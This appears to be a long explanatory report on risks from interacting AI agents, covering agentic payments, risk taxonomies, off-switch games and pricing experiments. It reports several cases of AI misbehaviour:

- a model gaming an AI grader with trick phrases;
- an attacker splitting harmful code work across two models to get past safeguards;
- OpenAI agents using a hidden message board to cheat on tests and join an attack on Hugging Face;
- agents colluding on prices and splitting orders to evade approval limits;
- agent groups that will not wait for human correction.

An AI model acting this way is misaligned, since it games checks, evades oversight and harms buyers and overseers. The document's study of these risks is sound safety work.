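Outside tests, people use AI for shopping advice far more than for payment. In a Visa survey of 2,065 American consumers, 72% had used an AI assistant, but only 23% trusted generative AI to handle payments for them. The share rose to 61% when they were asked about trusting Visa to manage such payments (Bacudo, 2026, *Visa survey finds trust gap in AI-powered payments*). Visa has a commercial interest in that last result, and the payment questions measured willingness rather than use.

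AI assistants account for less than 1% of visits to retailers' websites, according to a Bain analysis cited by Wahba (2026) in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*. But visits referred by AI to American retail sites rose 393% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. These figures count visits, not purchases, and many of the visitors are presumably people who clicked a link. Advice alone can still be very valuable to a retailer. Wahba also cites an estimate that Amazon's shopping assistant supported $12 billion in additional sales in 2025.

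The payment companies had expected faster progress. By December 2025, Visa had completed only hundreds of agent purchases in pilots, but it forecast millions by the 2026 holiday season (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). In September 2026, its chief executive, Ryan McInerney, acknowledged that consumers were using AI to shop but were not yet giving agents control of payment (PYMNTS, *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t*, 2026).

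Payments between programs are numerous but small. Visa reports that x402 carried about $15.0 million in 109.6 million transactions between May 2025 and 21 April 2026, excluding identified test payments and wash activity, which artificially inflates volume. The average payment was therefore about 14 cents. Visa's article gives the average as a fraction of a cent, which does not match its own totals. Perhaps the typical payment is that small and a few large ones raise the average. The Machine Payments Protocol carried about $25,000 in roughly 115,000 transactions in its first few weeks, an average of about 22 cents.

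In China, the large mobile payment service Alipay announced in February 2026 that its AI Pay product had handled more than 120 million transactions in one week. Most came through Alibaba's Qwen chatbot, where people mainly ordered food and drinks. The total since launch was 300 million by late May, according to FashionUnited's *Alipay introduces artificial intelligence payment infrastructure*. If Alipay counted both figures in the same way, the service averaged at most about 12 million transactions a week after February, a tenth of the February figure. That average is still far higher than any published Western figure for consumer purchases by agents.

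Agents may have little independence in many of these Chinese purchases. "Automatic" payment there means that the user authorises a purchase in advance and the agent acts within the limits of that authorisation, according to *AI支付进入“ChatGPT时刻”？* ("Has AI payment reached its 'ChatGPT moment'?") (李, 2026). Of four executives who praised the technology on a Shanghai panel that September, only one had used it, to buy nuts and seaweed for a little over 40 yuan. However, Alipay is moving towards greater independence, and has announced a feature that buys an item automatically once the price falls below the user's target, according to *支付宝推出三大“AI收”能力，机器狗也能自己买单* (李, 2026), a report on the same Shanghai conference.

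### Agents on both sides of a sale

Researchers worry about markets where agents have discretion on both sides, with one trying to pay less and the other trying to charge more. Few of the purchases above work this way. A ChatGPT Wallet user approves each basket, and the seller is usually an ordinary website with a posted price. x402 has software on both sides, but the fee for each request is fixed, so there is nothing to negotiate.

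Some products come closer to transactions between agents. In March 2026, Walmart announced that it would put its shopping agent, Sparky, inside ChatGPT. Forrester found it unclear whether Sparky would handle payments itself. In June, Mastercard introduced a service for transactions between agents. Forrester expects such payments to spread first between businesses, which make the same purchases repeatedly and already automate much of the work.

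The tools for agents to trade with one another exist, and programs already make many small payments to each other. But the published figures do not show a sizeable market in which agents with different owners negotiate prices, and they do not separate such deals from other AI-assisted purchases. The lack of well-documented price-fixing or manipulation in these markets is weak evidence that they are safe, because agents have had few opportunities for either.

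## Reports that classify multi-agent risks

Agents with different owners still rarely bargain or compete with each other, so researchers have had to classify multi-agent risks before seeing many of them. The main attempt is the February 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues. Its 44 authors work at universities, AI companies and research groups, and not all of them endorse every claim in it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, a summary from the same month, says that most of the dynamics it describes had not yet emerged.

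### How goals determine the type of failure

Hammond and colleagues derive three failure modes from whether people want the agents to cooperate or compete and how much the agents' objectives overlap.

When people want agents to cooperate, the failure is miscoordination if the agents' objectives are identical and conflict if they only partly overlap. The report leaves out completely opposed objectives, because one agent can then gain only what another loses, so cooperating cannot benefit both. When people want agents to compete, as in a market, the failure is collusion, which can occur even if the agents' objectives are identical.

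The same behaviour can therefore be a success in one system and a failure in another, so people have to specify what a system is for before they can classify its failures. For example, delivery agents are doing their job when they exchange information to agree on a time, but sellers' agents that do so to agree on a price are colluding.

The authors tested miscoordination with two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They trained one on American driving rules, which taught it to pull over to the right for an ambulance, and the other on Indian rules, which taught it to pull over to the left. When an ambulance approached from behind on a two-lane road, the models blocked it in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The authors designed the experiment to produce this conflict, so the failure rate doesn't show how often agents would conflict in real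 use. But each model followed its own country's rules correctly, so testing either one alone would not have revealed the problem.

### Seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues also list seven "risk factors", or mechanisms that can lead to these failures. The factors overlap. For example, a dispute might begin because two agents have different information, escalate because each reacts to the other, and continue because neither trusts the other to keep to a settlement.

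Information asymmetry means that agents know different things that matter to a joint decision. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent may each hide the price they would accept. Each must then weigh a better deal against the risk that the other walks away, and some sales that would have benefited both never happen. Agents may also profit from deceiving others. In a simulated market, a trading program trained to maximise profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, which misled the other traders.

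Network effects are changes in a group's behaviour caused by how its members are connected. In an experiment for the report, GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with a humorous tone, and tried to answer the questions from each new version. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Some of the decline presumably came from omissions, since a humorous version of a news story can drop details without stating anything false. Still, someone who read only the final version could not tell which facts were missing.

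Selection pressures determine which behaviours survive training and use. Developers who keep the agents that outperform their rivals may favour aggressive or deceptive ones. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which groups of language models played a repeated social dilemma and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Groups of Claude models continued to cooperate about 80–90% of the time. GPT-4 groups started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini groups often fell below 60%.

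Destabilising dynamics arise when agents adapt to one another and produce feedback loops, cycles or sudden changes. The main case study is the 2010 flash crash. In a smaller example from 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept adjusting to each other's prices until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million.

Problems of commitment and trust occur when agents cannot make credible promises and so miss deals that would help both sides. Giving agents a way to bind themselves creates a different danger, because it also makes their threats credible. A historical example is the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. To work as a deterrent, it had to be hard to stop, which would also have made a false alarm hard to correct.

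Emergent agency means that a group has goals or abilities that none of its members has. A termite colony can build a mound, although no single termite could. Hammond and colleagues imagine a social network whose AI moderation programs each try to increase engagement or filter unwanted posts, but together steer users' political views. They call this part of their report speculative and know of no example of emergent agency among advanced AI agents.

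Multi-agent security covers attacks and weaknesses that exist because many agents interact, including attacks by one model on another that supervises it. In one experiment, researchers trained a small model, Llama 2 7B Chat, on 120 invented documents that mentioned phrases capable of tricking language models. They then asked it to write film reviews that would score as highly as possible on a scale of 0 to 10. The model used such a phrase to obtain scores of 1,000 in about 4% of cases when told that another model would do the scoring, but never tried this when told that a person would. Nobody had asked it to cheat, although the training documents had described the trick. When asked for the lowest possible score, it went slightly beyond those documents by adapting the phrase to get −1,000.

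Ten of the report's 13 case studies are experiments. The report's authors ran three of them (the ambulance, the rewritten articles and the film reviews), and other researchers ran the other seven. The remaining three case studies are historical: the flash crash, Dead Hand, and the spread of pricing software among German petrol stations from 2017. None of those three involved a language model, so the case studies' evidence about language-model agents comes entirely from experiments. Emergent agency is the only factor without its own case study.

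### Mistakes, feedback and governance

Later reports divided the field differently because they were written for different purposes. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, consider only organisations that control all the agents involved, as most current users do. They wrote the report at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, with support from the Australian government's industry department. When one organisation sets every agent's task, unreliability tends to matter more than clashing interests, and most of their six failure modes are kinds of mistake:

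- **Cascading reliability failures:** one agent makes an error and others build on it.
- **Communication failures:** agents misread, forget or ignore messages.
- **Monoculture collapse:** agents built on similar models share the same blind spot.
- **Conformity bias:** agents agree with one another instead of checking.
- **Deficient theory of mind:** agents misjudge what others know or will do.
- **Mixed motive dynamics:** agents pursue their own targets at the organisation's expense.

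Hammond and colleagues' three failure modes all fit within the last item. The other five cover failures, such as an agent misreading a chart, that don't stem from incentive problems and that the earlier scheme treats in less depth.

Reid and colleagues illustrate each failure with an invented case. In one, a forecasting agent misreads 10.5K units on a chart as 105K. Other agents then order materials, rearrange the factory and book lorries for ten times the real demand. In another, one agent must keep products in stock and a second must limit the cash tied up in them. The second requires approval for any order above $10,000, so the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999.

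Monoculture and conformity may need different remedies. Five fraud-detection agents built on one model may all miss the same scam without communicating, and switching some of them to other models could help. Agents that talk one another into an error may need to answer separately before they confer, whichever models they use.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) focuses on harm to a large part of society. The researchers, from the German institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, collected risks from earlier studies and then built two scenarios to find more.

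The first scenario is an electricity grid in which agents for households, power companies and network operators respond to changing prices. If many respond in the same way, they may all buy or sell at once, as in a financial panic, which could cause a blackout. The second is a welfare system in which agents act for both citizens and public authorities. One agent's mistaken assessment of a person spreads to other agents, and the agents' shared judgements gradually become a ranking of citizens that nobody designed and is hard to contest.

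Darius and colleagues look for feedback between individual agents and the whole system. A loop tends to settle if some signals reinforce a change and others restrain it, but the change can keep growing if every signal reinforces it, as happened in the flash crash. Designers can therefore check whether anything will slow the loop down. The scenarios can't show how likely such a loop is, especially because the grid scenario assumes AI agents at every level from household appliances to international power lines.

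In August 2026 the Gradient Institute team extended its work to agents with different owners. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the same Australian department, sort systems into three tiers according to who can govern them:

| Tier | Who governs the agents | Where controls come from |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs them all | That organisation |
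| Federated governance | Several organisations share an environment under agreed rules | Mostly the shared rules |
| Open environment | No central authority | Public infrastructure and collective action |

Each tier adds new failures to those of the tier before, and any one company can do less to remedy them. An insurer can change or stop every agent in its own claims department. It loses that power when its agents enter a marketplace with other firms' agents, and on the open internet it may not know whose agents it is dealing with. For each risk, the 2026 report identifies who could act, or describes the gap where nobody can, but it makes no policy recommendations.

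### A bidding war under each scheme

Suppose two manufacturers each need 500 sensors, and a supplier has 1,000 for sale at €10 each. There are enough for both, but neither company's purchasing agent knows how many the other wants, and both have instructions to buy all 500. Whenever one makes an offer, the other offers 5% more. After ten increases, the price is about €16.29. The supplier then sells 500 sensors to each company at that price, so each pays over €3,100 more than necessary.

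| Scheme | Classification of the bidding war |
|---|---|
| Hammond and colleagues | Conflict between the buyers, caused by information asymmetry and destabilising dynamics |
| Reid and colleagues, 2025 | Out of scope, because the agents have different owners; between two departments of one company, mixed motive dynamics or deficient theory of mind |
| Darius and colleagues | A self-reinforcing loop, but not a systemic risk unless it spread far enough to harm society |
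| Reid and colleagues, 2026 | Federated governance if both companies use a marketplace with agreed rules; otherwise an open environment |

The label "conflict" depends on whose interests count. Both buyers did worse than they could have, but the supplier gained exactly what they lost, so no other price would have been better for all three. If the two purchasing agents had instead agreed to stop at €10, they would have avoided the conflict, but a competition authority might have called their agreement collusion, which is another failure mode. Hammond and colleagues' scheme makes this choice visible but leaves others to decide whether buyers ought to compete.

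The governance tiers help more with deciding what to do than with explaining why the price rose. Either company could cap its own agent's offers, for instance with a signed spending limit like those AP2 provides. A marketplace could go further by pausing the bidding or telling both agents that there is enough stock for both orders. On the open internet, nobody would have the authority to pause the bidding.

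In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues distinguish a failure mode, which is a way a system could fail, from a risk, which also includes how likely the failure is and how much harm it would do. This distinction applies to all four schemes, which mainly describe failure modes. They give researchers common names, help companies notice types of failure missing from their safety plans, and show where evidence is lacking, as with emergent agency. But listing a failure doesn't show that it is common, and giving seven factors separate headings doesn't show that they deserve equal attention.

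Agreement among the four reports is also weaker evidence than it might seem. Three of them came after Hammond and colleagues' work, two of those three have mostly the same authors, and Darius and colleagues rely partly on the same experiments as Hammond and colleagues.

### What 272 experts ranked highest

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts to attach probabilities to a list of risks. The survey ran for three rounds in late 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which participants give ratings and reasons anonymously, read one another's responses and can then revise their own. The anonymity lets participants learn from an argument without knowing who made it.

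The experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). A catastrophic outcome could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something harder to measure, such as democracy. The experts considered one future in which existing practices continue and another in which organisations take pragmatic precautions.

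The five risks with the highest expected severity if existing practices continue were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. Interactions between AI agents were not among them. Competitive dynamics comes closest, since it is a social dilemma, but the competitors are AI developers and states, not their agents.

On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if existing practices continue. With precautions, five risks still reached 10%, and all 24 stayed above 5%. These figures are hard to read as ordinary probabilities. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be about 85%. The risks overlap, so the experts' answers do not imply that total, and readers cannot simply add them up. Saeri and colleagues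 describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and warn that small changes to the definitions could move some risks across the 10% line.

The ranking also depends on how the list divides the risks. Its categories come from a database that files each documented risk under only its most relevant heading. An attack by hundreds of cooperating agents could count as a cyberattack, a dangerous capability or a multi-agent failure, and counting it under one heading makes the others look smaller. The absence of multi-agent risks from the top five is therefore weak evidence that the experts thought agent interactions were safe. The survey shows what a large group of informed people believed in late 2025, which is useful for setting priorities when there is little data. It cannot replace the data, and the experts answered before much of the growth in agent use during 2026.

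### A separate risk or an amplifier?

The overlap between categories suggests the broader objection that interaction between agents mostly amplifies other risks and should not count as a separate one. Interaction leads to familiar harms such as fraud, false information, cyberattacks and high prices. Listing it separately could lead people to count the same harm twice, or to study exotic group behaviour when they should be making individual models more reliable.

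Several of the reports' examples support this view. The factory prepared for 105,000 units because one agent could not read a chart, and a better model would have prevented the entire cascade. The news articles lost facts because a single model rewrote them inaccurately eight times in a row. Reid and colleagues list amplifying existing risks as one of the main features of multi-agent systems, alongside new kinds of failure.

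Some failures would remain even if every agent were repaired. Hammond and colleagues exclude any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with one AI system. Conflict between loyal agents with different principals meets that criterion. In the bidding war, both purchasing agents followed their instructions, so neither company would find a fault to fix. Formal arguments about groups also suggest that repairing each agent is not enough.

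Combining models can also create a danger that tests of each one would miss. Hammond and colleagues cite a study by Jones and colleagues in which an attacker used two models to produce computer code with deliberate security flaws. Claude 3 Opus was capable but had strict safeguards, while Llama 2 70B had lost its safeguards but was less skilled. Alone, each model succeeded less than 3% of the time. When the attacker gave the hard but harmless parts to Claude and the harmful parts to Llama, the success rate rose to 43%. A developer who tested only its own model would have underestimated the danger, although a sceptic could fairly call this ordinary misuse by a person with two tools.

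The objection seems right about part of the field. Hammond and colleagues' rule is loose enough to include risks that are merely much harder to manage with several agents, such as error cascades. Conflict and collusion, by contrast, require at least two agents by definition. They are more useful in a list of causes than in a list of harms, where they may add little because the damage usually has another name already. Addressing these causes may require a marketplace rule or an agreement between companies, which no developer can supply by improving its own model.

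## Why safe agents need not make a safe group

A property composes if a group has it whenever every member has it. Being made of steel composes, since a machine built from steel parts is a steel machine, but being light enough for a lift does not, since ten people who could each ride alone may overload it together. A laboratory that tests one model at a time and declares it safe to deploy among others assumes that safety composes. There are several reasons to doubt this assumption, though each depends on a premise a critic could reject.

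### Reasonable choices with a bad total

The argument from social dilemmas has three premises, all of which are true of the boats on the lake: each agent serves its own principal, each agent's result depends on what the others do, and nobody can make them all follow a better plan.

In the Google DeepMind paper *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe a possible version of this among AI assistants, which they call high-frequency negotiation. If an assistant gets better terms by negotiating faster than its rivals, every user has a reason to pay for more speed.

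Suppose two AI assistants are dividing €100 between their users. If they are equally fast, each user gets €50. Either assistant can spend €10 of its user's money on extra computing to work faster. If only one does, its user gets €70 before that expense and the other user gets €30. Buying therefore leaves a user with €60 instead of €50 if the other assistant stays slow, and with €40 instead of €30 if the other speeds up. Both assistants buy, and each user ends up with €40 instead of €50. The extra computing may not be entirely wasted, since Tomašev and colleagues suggest that it could be used to find deals that suit both users better.

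The argument's easiest premise to dispute is that nobody can hold the agents to a better plan. Software agents can easily exchange messages, keep records and sign contracts, and a marketplace could charge for speed. In this example, any fee above €10 would remove the reason to buy. The argument is therefore strongest where agents interact without a shared rule-maker.

### Copies that fail together

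Suppose 100 agents each make a mistake on 1% of inputs. Their mistakes might be independent, or the agents might be identical copies that all face the same input.

| | Independent mistakes | Identical copies, same input |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of agents wrong | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one is wrong | 63% | 1% |
| Chance that at least half are wrong | About 6 × 10⁻⁷² | 1% |

A test of any single agent would find the same 1% error rate whether the agents were independent or copies of one another. Copies make mistakes on fewer occasions than independent agents, but whenever one is wrong, they all are. These shared errors also weaken the common safeguard of having several agents vote. A majority of three independent agents would be wrong about 0.03% of the time, whereas a majority of three copies would be wrong 1% of the time, the same as a single agent.

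Real copies rarely match this extreme. Models usually generate text with some randomness, and two copies working for different customers read different documents. Researchers have to measure how closely their errors match. But if only a tenth of each agent's mistakes came from a cause that affected all 100 at once, at least half would still fail together on about one input in a thousand.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation in August 2026, Anderson argued that misbehaviour could also be correlated across agents. Many agents inside a company may work on the same codebase or read the same website, so one piece of text could make them all misbehave. This could happen even if no agent had a hidden goal that it pursued everywhere, so evidence that models lack such goals would not rule it out. Anderson recommends monitoring agents with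 a different model, ideally from a different family.

### Agents that accept correction only when alone

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, models why an agent might allow this without a rule requiring it. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve or stop the action. Its goal is to do what the person values, but it is unsure how much the person values this action.

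Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. The agent's uncertainty leads it to wait for a person who knows the true value, because that person will allow the action only if it is good, which makes waiting worth 6 on average.

In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) model several such agents together, which choose simultaneously and cannot communicate. An agent counts as individually corrigible if, when all the others are off, waiting is at least as good for it as acting or switching off.

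The test for the group uses the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. A group is corrigible if it is an equilibrium for every agent to wait and if, in every equilibrium, waiting is at least as good for each agent as its alternatives. Agrawal and colleagues consider only equilibria in which agents do not choose at random.

Agrawal and colleagues' simplest example appears in an earlier version of their paper. In it, two countries' AI systems detect a threat to undersea cables, and each can respond at once or wait for human approval. The payoffs are as follows, with A's first.

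| | B acts | B waits | B switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **A waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| **A switches off** | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If agent B is off, agent A gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so A is corrigible on its own. By symmetry, so is B. But if B acts, A gets 3 by acting and only 2 by waiting. It is therefore an equilibrium for both agents to act, and the group is not corrigible.

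It is also an equilibrium for both systems to wait, and a better one for both countries. If B will not switch itself off, acting is better for A only if A thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to act. A single trustworthy message between the systems might prevent the bad outcome. The example is only an illustration, since the paper's main model has a single overseer and gives every agent the same payoff.

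An example within that main model is harder to dismiss. Two agents each control an advertising campaign for the same firm, and a marketing manager can stop a campaign only if its agent waits. If both campaigns run, they split one budget 40/60. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, but is very unsure of both figures.

If the other campaign is off, waiting is worth 0.49 to either agent and launching 0.48, so either would wait. But if the other agent launches, waiting lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money. Launching is then better for both agents, worth −0.10 rather than −0.18 to the first and 0.10 rather than 0.03 to the second. The only equilibrium is for both to launch, even though both want the firm to make money.

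This depends heavily on the manager making mistakes. The manager knows the true values but chooses with some randomness, favouring better options. If the manager always chose the best option, waiting could never do worse than launching, because it would only give the manager more options. The agents also disagree about which campaign is good, know that they disagree, and do not revise their views.

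If the value of several actions together is the sum of their separate values, individually corrigible agents always form a corrigible group, however many there are. A small interaction between the actions can break this guarantee. A lone agent waits if the value it expects from acting is between −σ²/2β and σ²/2β, where σ is its uncertainty and β is the randomness of the human's choices. With both set to 1, the limits are −0.5 and 0.5, so an agent that expects 0.4 will wait. But if running both campaigns adds a fixed bonus of 0.15, launching is worth 0.55 once the other agent has launched, and the agent no longer waits.

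Agrawal and colleagues report similar failures for several other ways of combining values. Their result is mathematical, and they did not test it on language models. It also inherits weaknesses from the single-agent theory. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a forum post on a related model, finds that even one agent can become incorrigible after minor changes to the assumptions that the game is played once, the human is rational and feedback is free.

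Despite this result, designers may be able to build corrigible groups. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop had already shown in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) that giving agents suitable beliefs can produce corrigibility in particular cases.

### General capability from a network of specialists

A group of agents may also gain a dangerous ability that none of its members has. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, December 2025), by much of the Google DeepMind team behind *Virtual Agent Economies*, suggests that this may happen with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do. AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that are each too limited to count as AGI alone.

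The hypothesis rests on differences in agents' abilities, tools and costs, and on the connections between them. A cheap specialist is often better value than the most capable model, and standards such as MCP and A2A let agents find and use one another's skills. To write a financial report, for example, one agent could assign the search for company filings to a second, the extraction of figures to a third and the trend analysis to a fourth.

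It might be hard to tell when such a network had formed, and testing its members individually would not show what it could do as a group. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that regularly solve tasks no single member could, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information. A better coordinating program could also suddenly make a network more capable without any change to the agents.

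The patchwork will be the first AGI only if individual models remain limited for long enough, which is doubtful. The paper cites evidence that most models could not complete software tasks that take people three hours. But by late 2026, leading models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and a single agent could plausibly do every step of that financial report. Tomašev and colleagues argue that their safeguards would still be useful if one model became general first, because several AGIs would also interact.

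They propose four layers of safeguards:

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Shape how agents deal with one another | Controlled links to the outside world, identities tied to legal owners, deposits that agents lose for misconduct, automatic halts |
| Baseline agent safety | Admit only agents that meet minimum standards | Reliable shutdown, resistance to malicious prompts |
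| Monitoring and oversight | Catch failures that the rules did not anticipate | Live risk indicators, independent human overseers, deliberate attacks to find weaknesses |
| Regulation | Supply outside authority | Liability rules, insurance, limits on concentrated power, international standards |

The market layer draws on *Virtual Agent Economies*, published three months earlier. It classifies markets among agents by whether someone designed them and by how easily events inside them affect the human economy. Tomašev and colleagues expected that, by default, an unplanned market would emerge with few barriers between it and the human economy, so something like the 2010 flash crash could spread to ordinary businesses. They preferred a designed market with controls on how it affects the human economy, but no single company or government can create those controls alone.

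The two papers use markets for somewhat different purposes. Much of the earlier one concerns fairness. For instance, every user's agent could receive an equal budget of a special currency to bid for shared computing power, which would partly offset the advantage of owning a better agent. *Distributional AGI Safety* uses market rules more to contain dangerous groups and to make agents pay for harm to others. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with near-duplicates makes everyone's searches worse. Agents would therefore pay a high fee to add an entry that is 95% redundant and a low fee to add new, verifiable information.

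Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a closed market is safer but has little economic value, and that every link to the outside is a possible route for harm. They also note that human reviewers could not keep up with a very large number of transactions, that safety checks may make careful agents slower and more expensive than careless ones, and that whoever controls the central registry could abuse it.

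Several layers of safeguards help only if they tend to fail for different reasons. If the trading agents, the monitors and the AI judges that settle contracts all run on the same model, one blind spot could cause several layers to fail at once.

### Whether rogue groups become more ambitious

Anderson makes a more speculative claim, that groups of agents acting against their developers' wishes will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that formed them. An agent with an ambitious goal is less likely to succeed alone, so it has more reason to recruit others. If agents in the group occasionally acquire new goals, the ambitious goals may spread further for the same reason. Attempts to remove such groups would leave behind the most covert and persistent ones.

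Anderson admits that the evidence is mixed. Greenblatt (2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate test environments used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and that 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents seem to have sought help mainly after getting stuck, which fits the claim about recruitment. But the group kept to the modest goal of getting the answers to its test.

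The same incident gives reason to doubt that persistent agents will also be ambitious. OpenAI cleared the message board without noticing it was there, and the agents eventually set it up again, but they were still only trying to get the answers.

### Would aligned agents take one another into account?

A critic could say that these group risks are an ordinary alignment problem, because an agent that really shared people's goals would consider how its choices combine with those of other agents. A participant in the forum discussion *Even if we solve alignment Moloch can still kill us* argues that most aligned AIs would want to avoid the harms of excessive competition, and that superhuman ones would probably be good at it, since people already manage it reasonably well.

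One response in that discussion is that AIs may be aligned more with companies or armies than with individual people, and that organisations with more ruthless AIs will gradually gain power. Customers also have little reason to pay for an agent that gives away their share of a deal.

The advertising example supports a better reply because both agents want the same firm to profit, so it does not depend on divided loyalties. Each agent would wait if it assumed the other was switched off, but they launch because they take each other into account. Good intentions also do nothing to keep 100 copies of a model from making the same errors, since that depends on how many different models deployers choose to use.

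The objection still has some force against the off-switch result, where agents wait only when they expect to gain by it. Developers could instead train agents to wait regardless of what they expect others to do, and a group of such agents would wait. But in the cable example, a country whose system always waits gets 2 instead of 3 when the other country's system acts. Its government would have a reason to remove the rule, and better training of either system would not change that.

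## Pricing experiments and collusion between AI sellers

Pricing is a fairly clean test of whether agents that each follow sensible instructions can together harm someone else. Economists can calculate the prices competing sellers would charge, then measure how far above them the agents' prices settle.

### Why four sellers might keep a price of 20

In a simple example of what economists call Bertrand competition, four sellers each pay 10 for a unit of the same product. Every round, buyers take 100 units from the seller with the lowest price, as long as it is no higher than 20, and split their orders equally if sellers tie.

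If all four sellers charge 15, each sells 25 units and earns 125. A seller that drops to 14.99 takes all 100 sales and earns 499. The others have the same reason to go lower, so the cuts continue until the price is close to 10 and nobody makes a profit. If all four charge 20 instead, each earns 250. A seller that undercuts at 19.99 earns 999, but only for one round. Once the others notice, they can cut their prices to 10, and everyone's profits disappear.

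Whether undercutting pays depends on how much a seller values later rounds. Let δ be the weight it gives to profit one round ahead, so that 100 next round is worth 100δ now and 100 the round after is worth 100δ². The weight reflects both the seller's patience and the chance that the market will continue. If the price war would last forever, the seller compares two totals:

- **Keeping the price at 20:** 250 + 250δ + 250δ² + … = 250/(1 − δ)
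- **Undercutting:** about 1,000 now and nothing afterwards

Keeping the price is at least as good when 250/(1 − δ) ≥ 1,000, which means δ ≥ 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. With *n* sellers the threshold is 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.875 for eight and 0.99 for a hundred.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma has the same logic, but here the people who lose are the buyers, who are not players in the game. Together they pay 1,000 more each round at a price of 20 than at a price of 10.

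Software can make the condition easier to meet by shortening the rounds. If a program checks rivals' prices every hour, profit in the next round counts almost as much as profit now. Slow detection makes the condition harder to meet. If rivals took two rounds to notice a price cut, the seller that made it would collect 1,000 twice, and the threshold would rise from 0.75 to about 0.87.

The calculation shows only that a high price can last. It also shows that a common price of 12 or 17 can last too, and sellers that expect one another to charge 10 have no reason to charge more. Researchers need experiments to find out which of these prices language models settle on.

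### The first experiments with language models

Economists had already studied simpler programs that learn by trial and error which price is most profitable, using a method called Q-learning. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found that such programs could learn to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. But *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that they often needed long training and that competitors might be able to exploit them.

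In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) examined whether language models avoid those obstacles. In their main experiment, two agents built on GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds. Before setting each price, an agent read recent prices, sales and profits, along with notes it had written to itself. The agents could not exchange messages. They were instructed to seek long-run profit, and the instructions did not mention collusion. Their prices settled above the competitive level.

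The wording of the instructions affected how far prices rose above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues told some agents to avoid actions that would undermine profitability, and reminded others that charging less than a competitor usually brings more sales. A manager could write either instruction without thinking about collusion, but both led to prices above the competitive level, and the first led to higher ones. Fish and colleagues analysed the agents' notes and found that concern about price wars helped explain the result.

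Newer models don't seem to have returned to competitive pricing. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tried the same prompts in a two-seller pilot with a more recent model, GPT-6-Luna. Cahyono wanted to test whether established collusion would persist, which required a comparison with new agents that priced competitively. The new agents didn't do so by default, so Cahyono switched from the market to a different task. The result is consistent with those from 2024, though it comes only from a pilot.

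### Anthropic's pricing game

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a Bertrand game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit.

The agents colluded when they had a private channel. In round 1, one told the others that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which niches each would serve. By round 3, they had explicitly agreed on price floors.

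Anthropic then removed all direct communication. The agents could still see a public board of listings, and they matched one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion, but the match alone doesn't prove it, because competing sellers with identical costs would also charge identical prices. The important figure is the matched price's margin over the wholesale price, but the article gives no price levels, profits or numbers of runs. The evidence for tacit agreements is therefore weaker than the evidence for explicit ones.

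Anthropic attributes the collusion to similarity, since agents with the same model and the same information tend to act alike. But similar agents do not reliably cooperate. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all defected at the same time even though they could talk to one another.

### Cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in simulated businesses, runs a longer and messier contest called Vending-Bench Arena. The agents each manage a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year. They buy stock, set prices and can email their rivals. Customers almost always choose the cheapest option. In tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the instructions included a threat to shut down underperforming agents, according to a page of notes on Anthropic's report about the model, titled *Andon Labs*.

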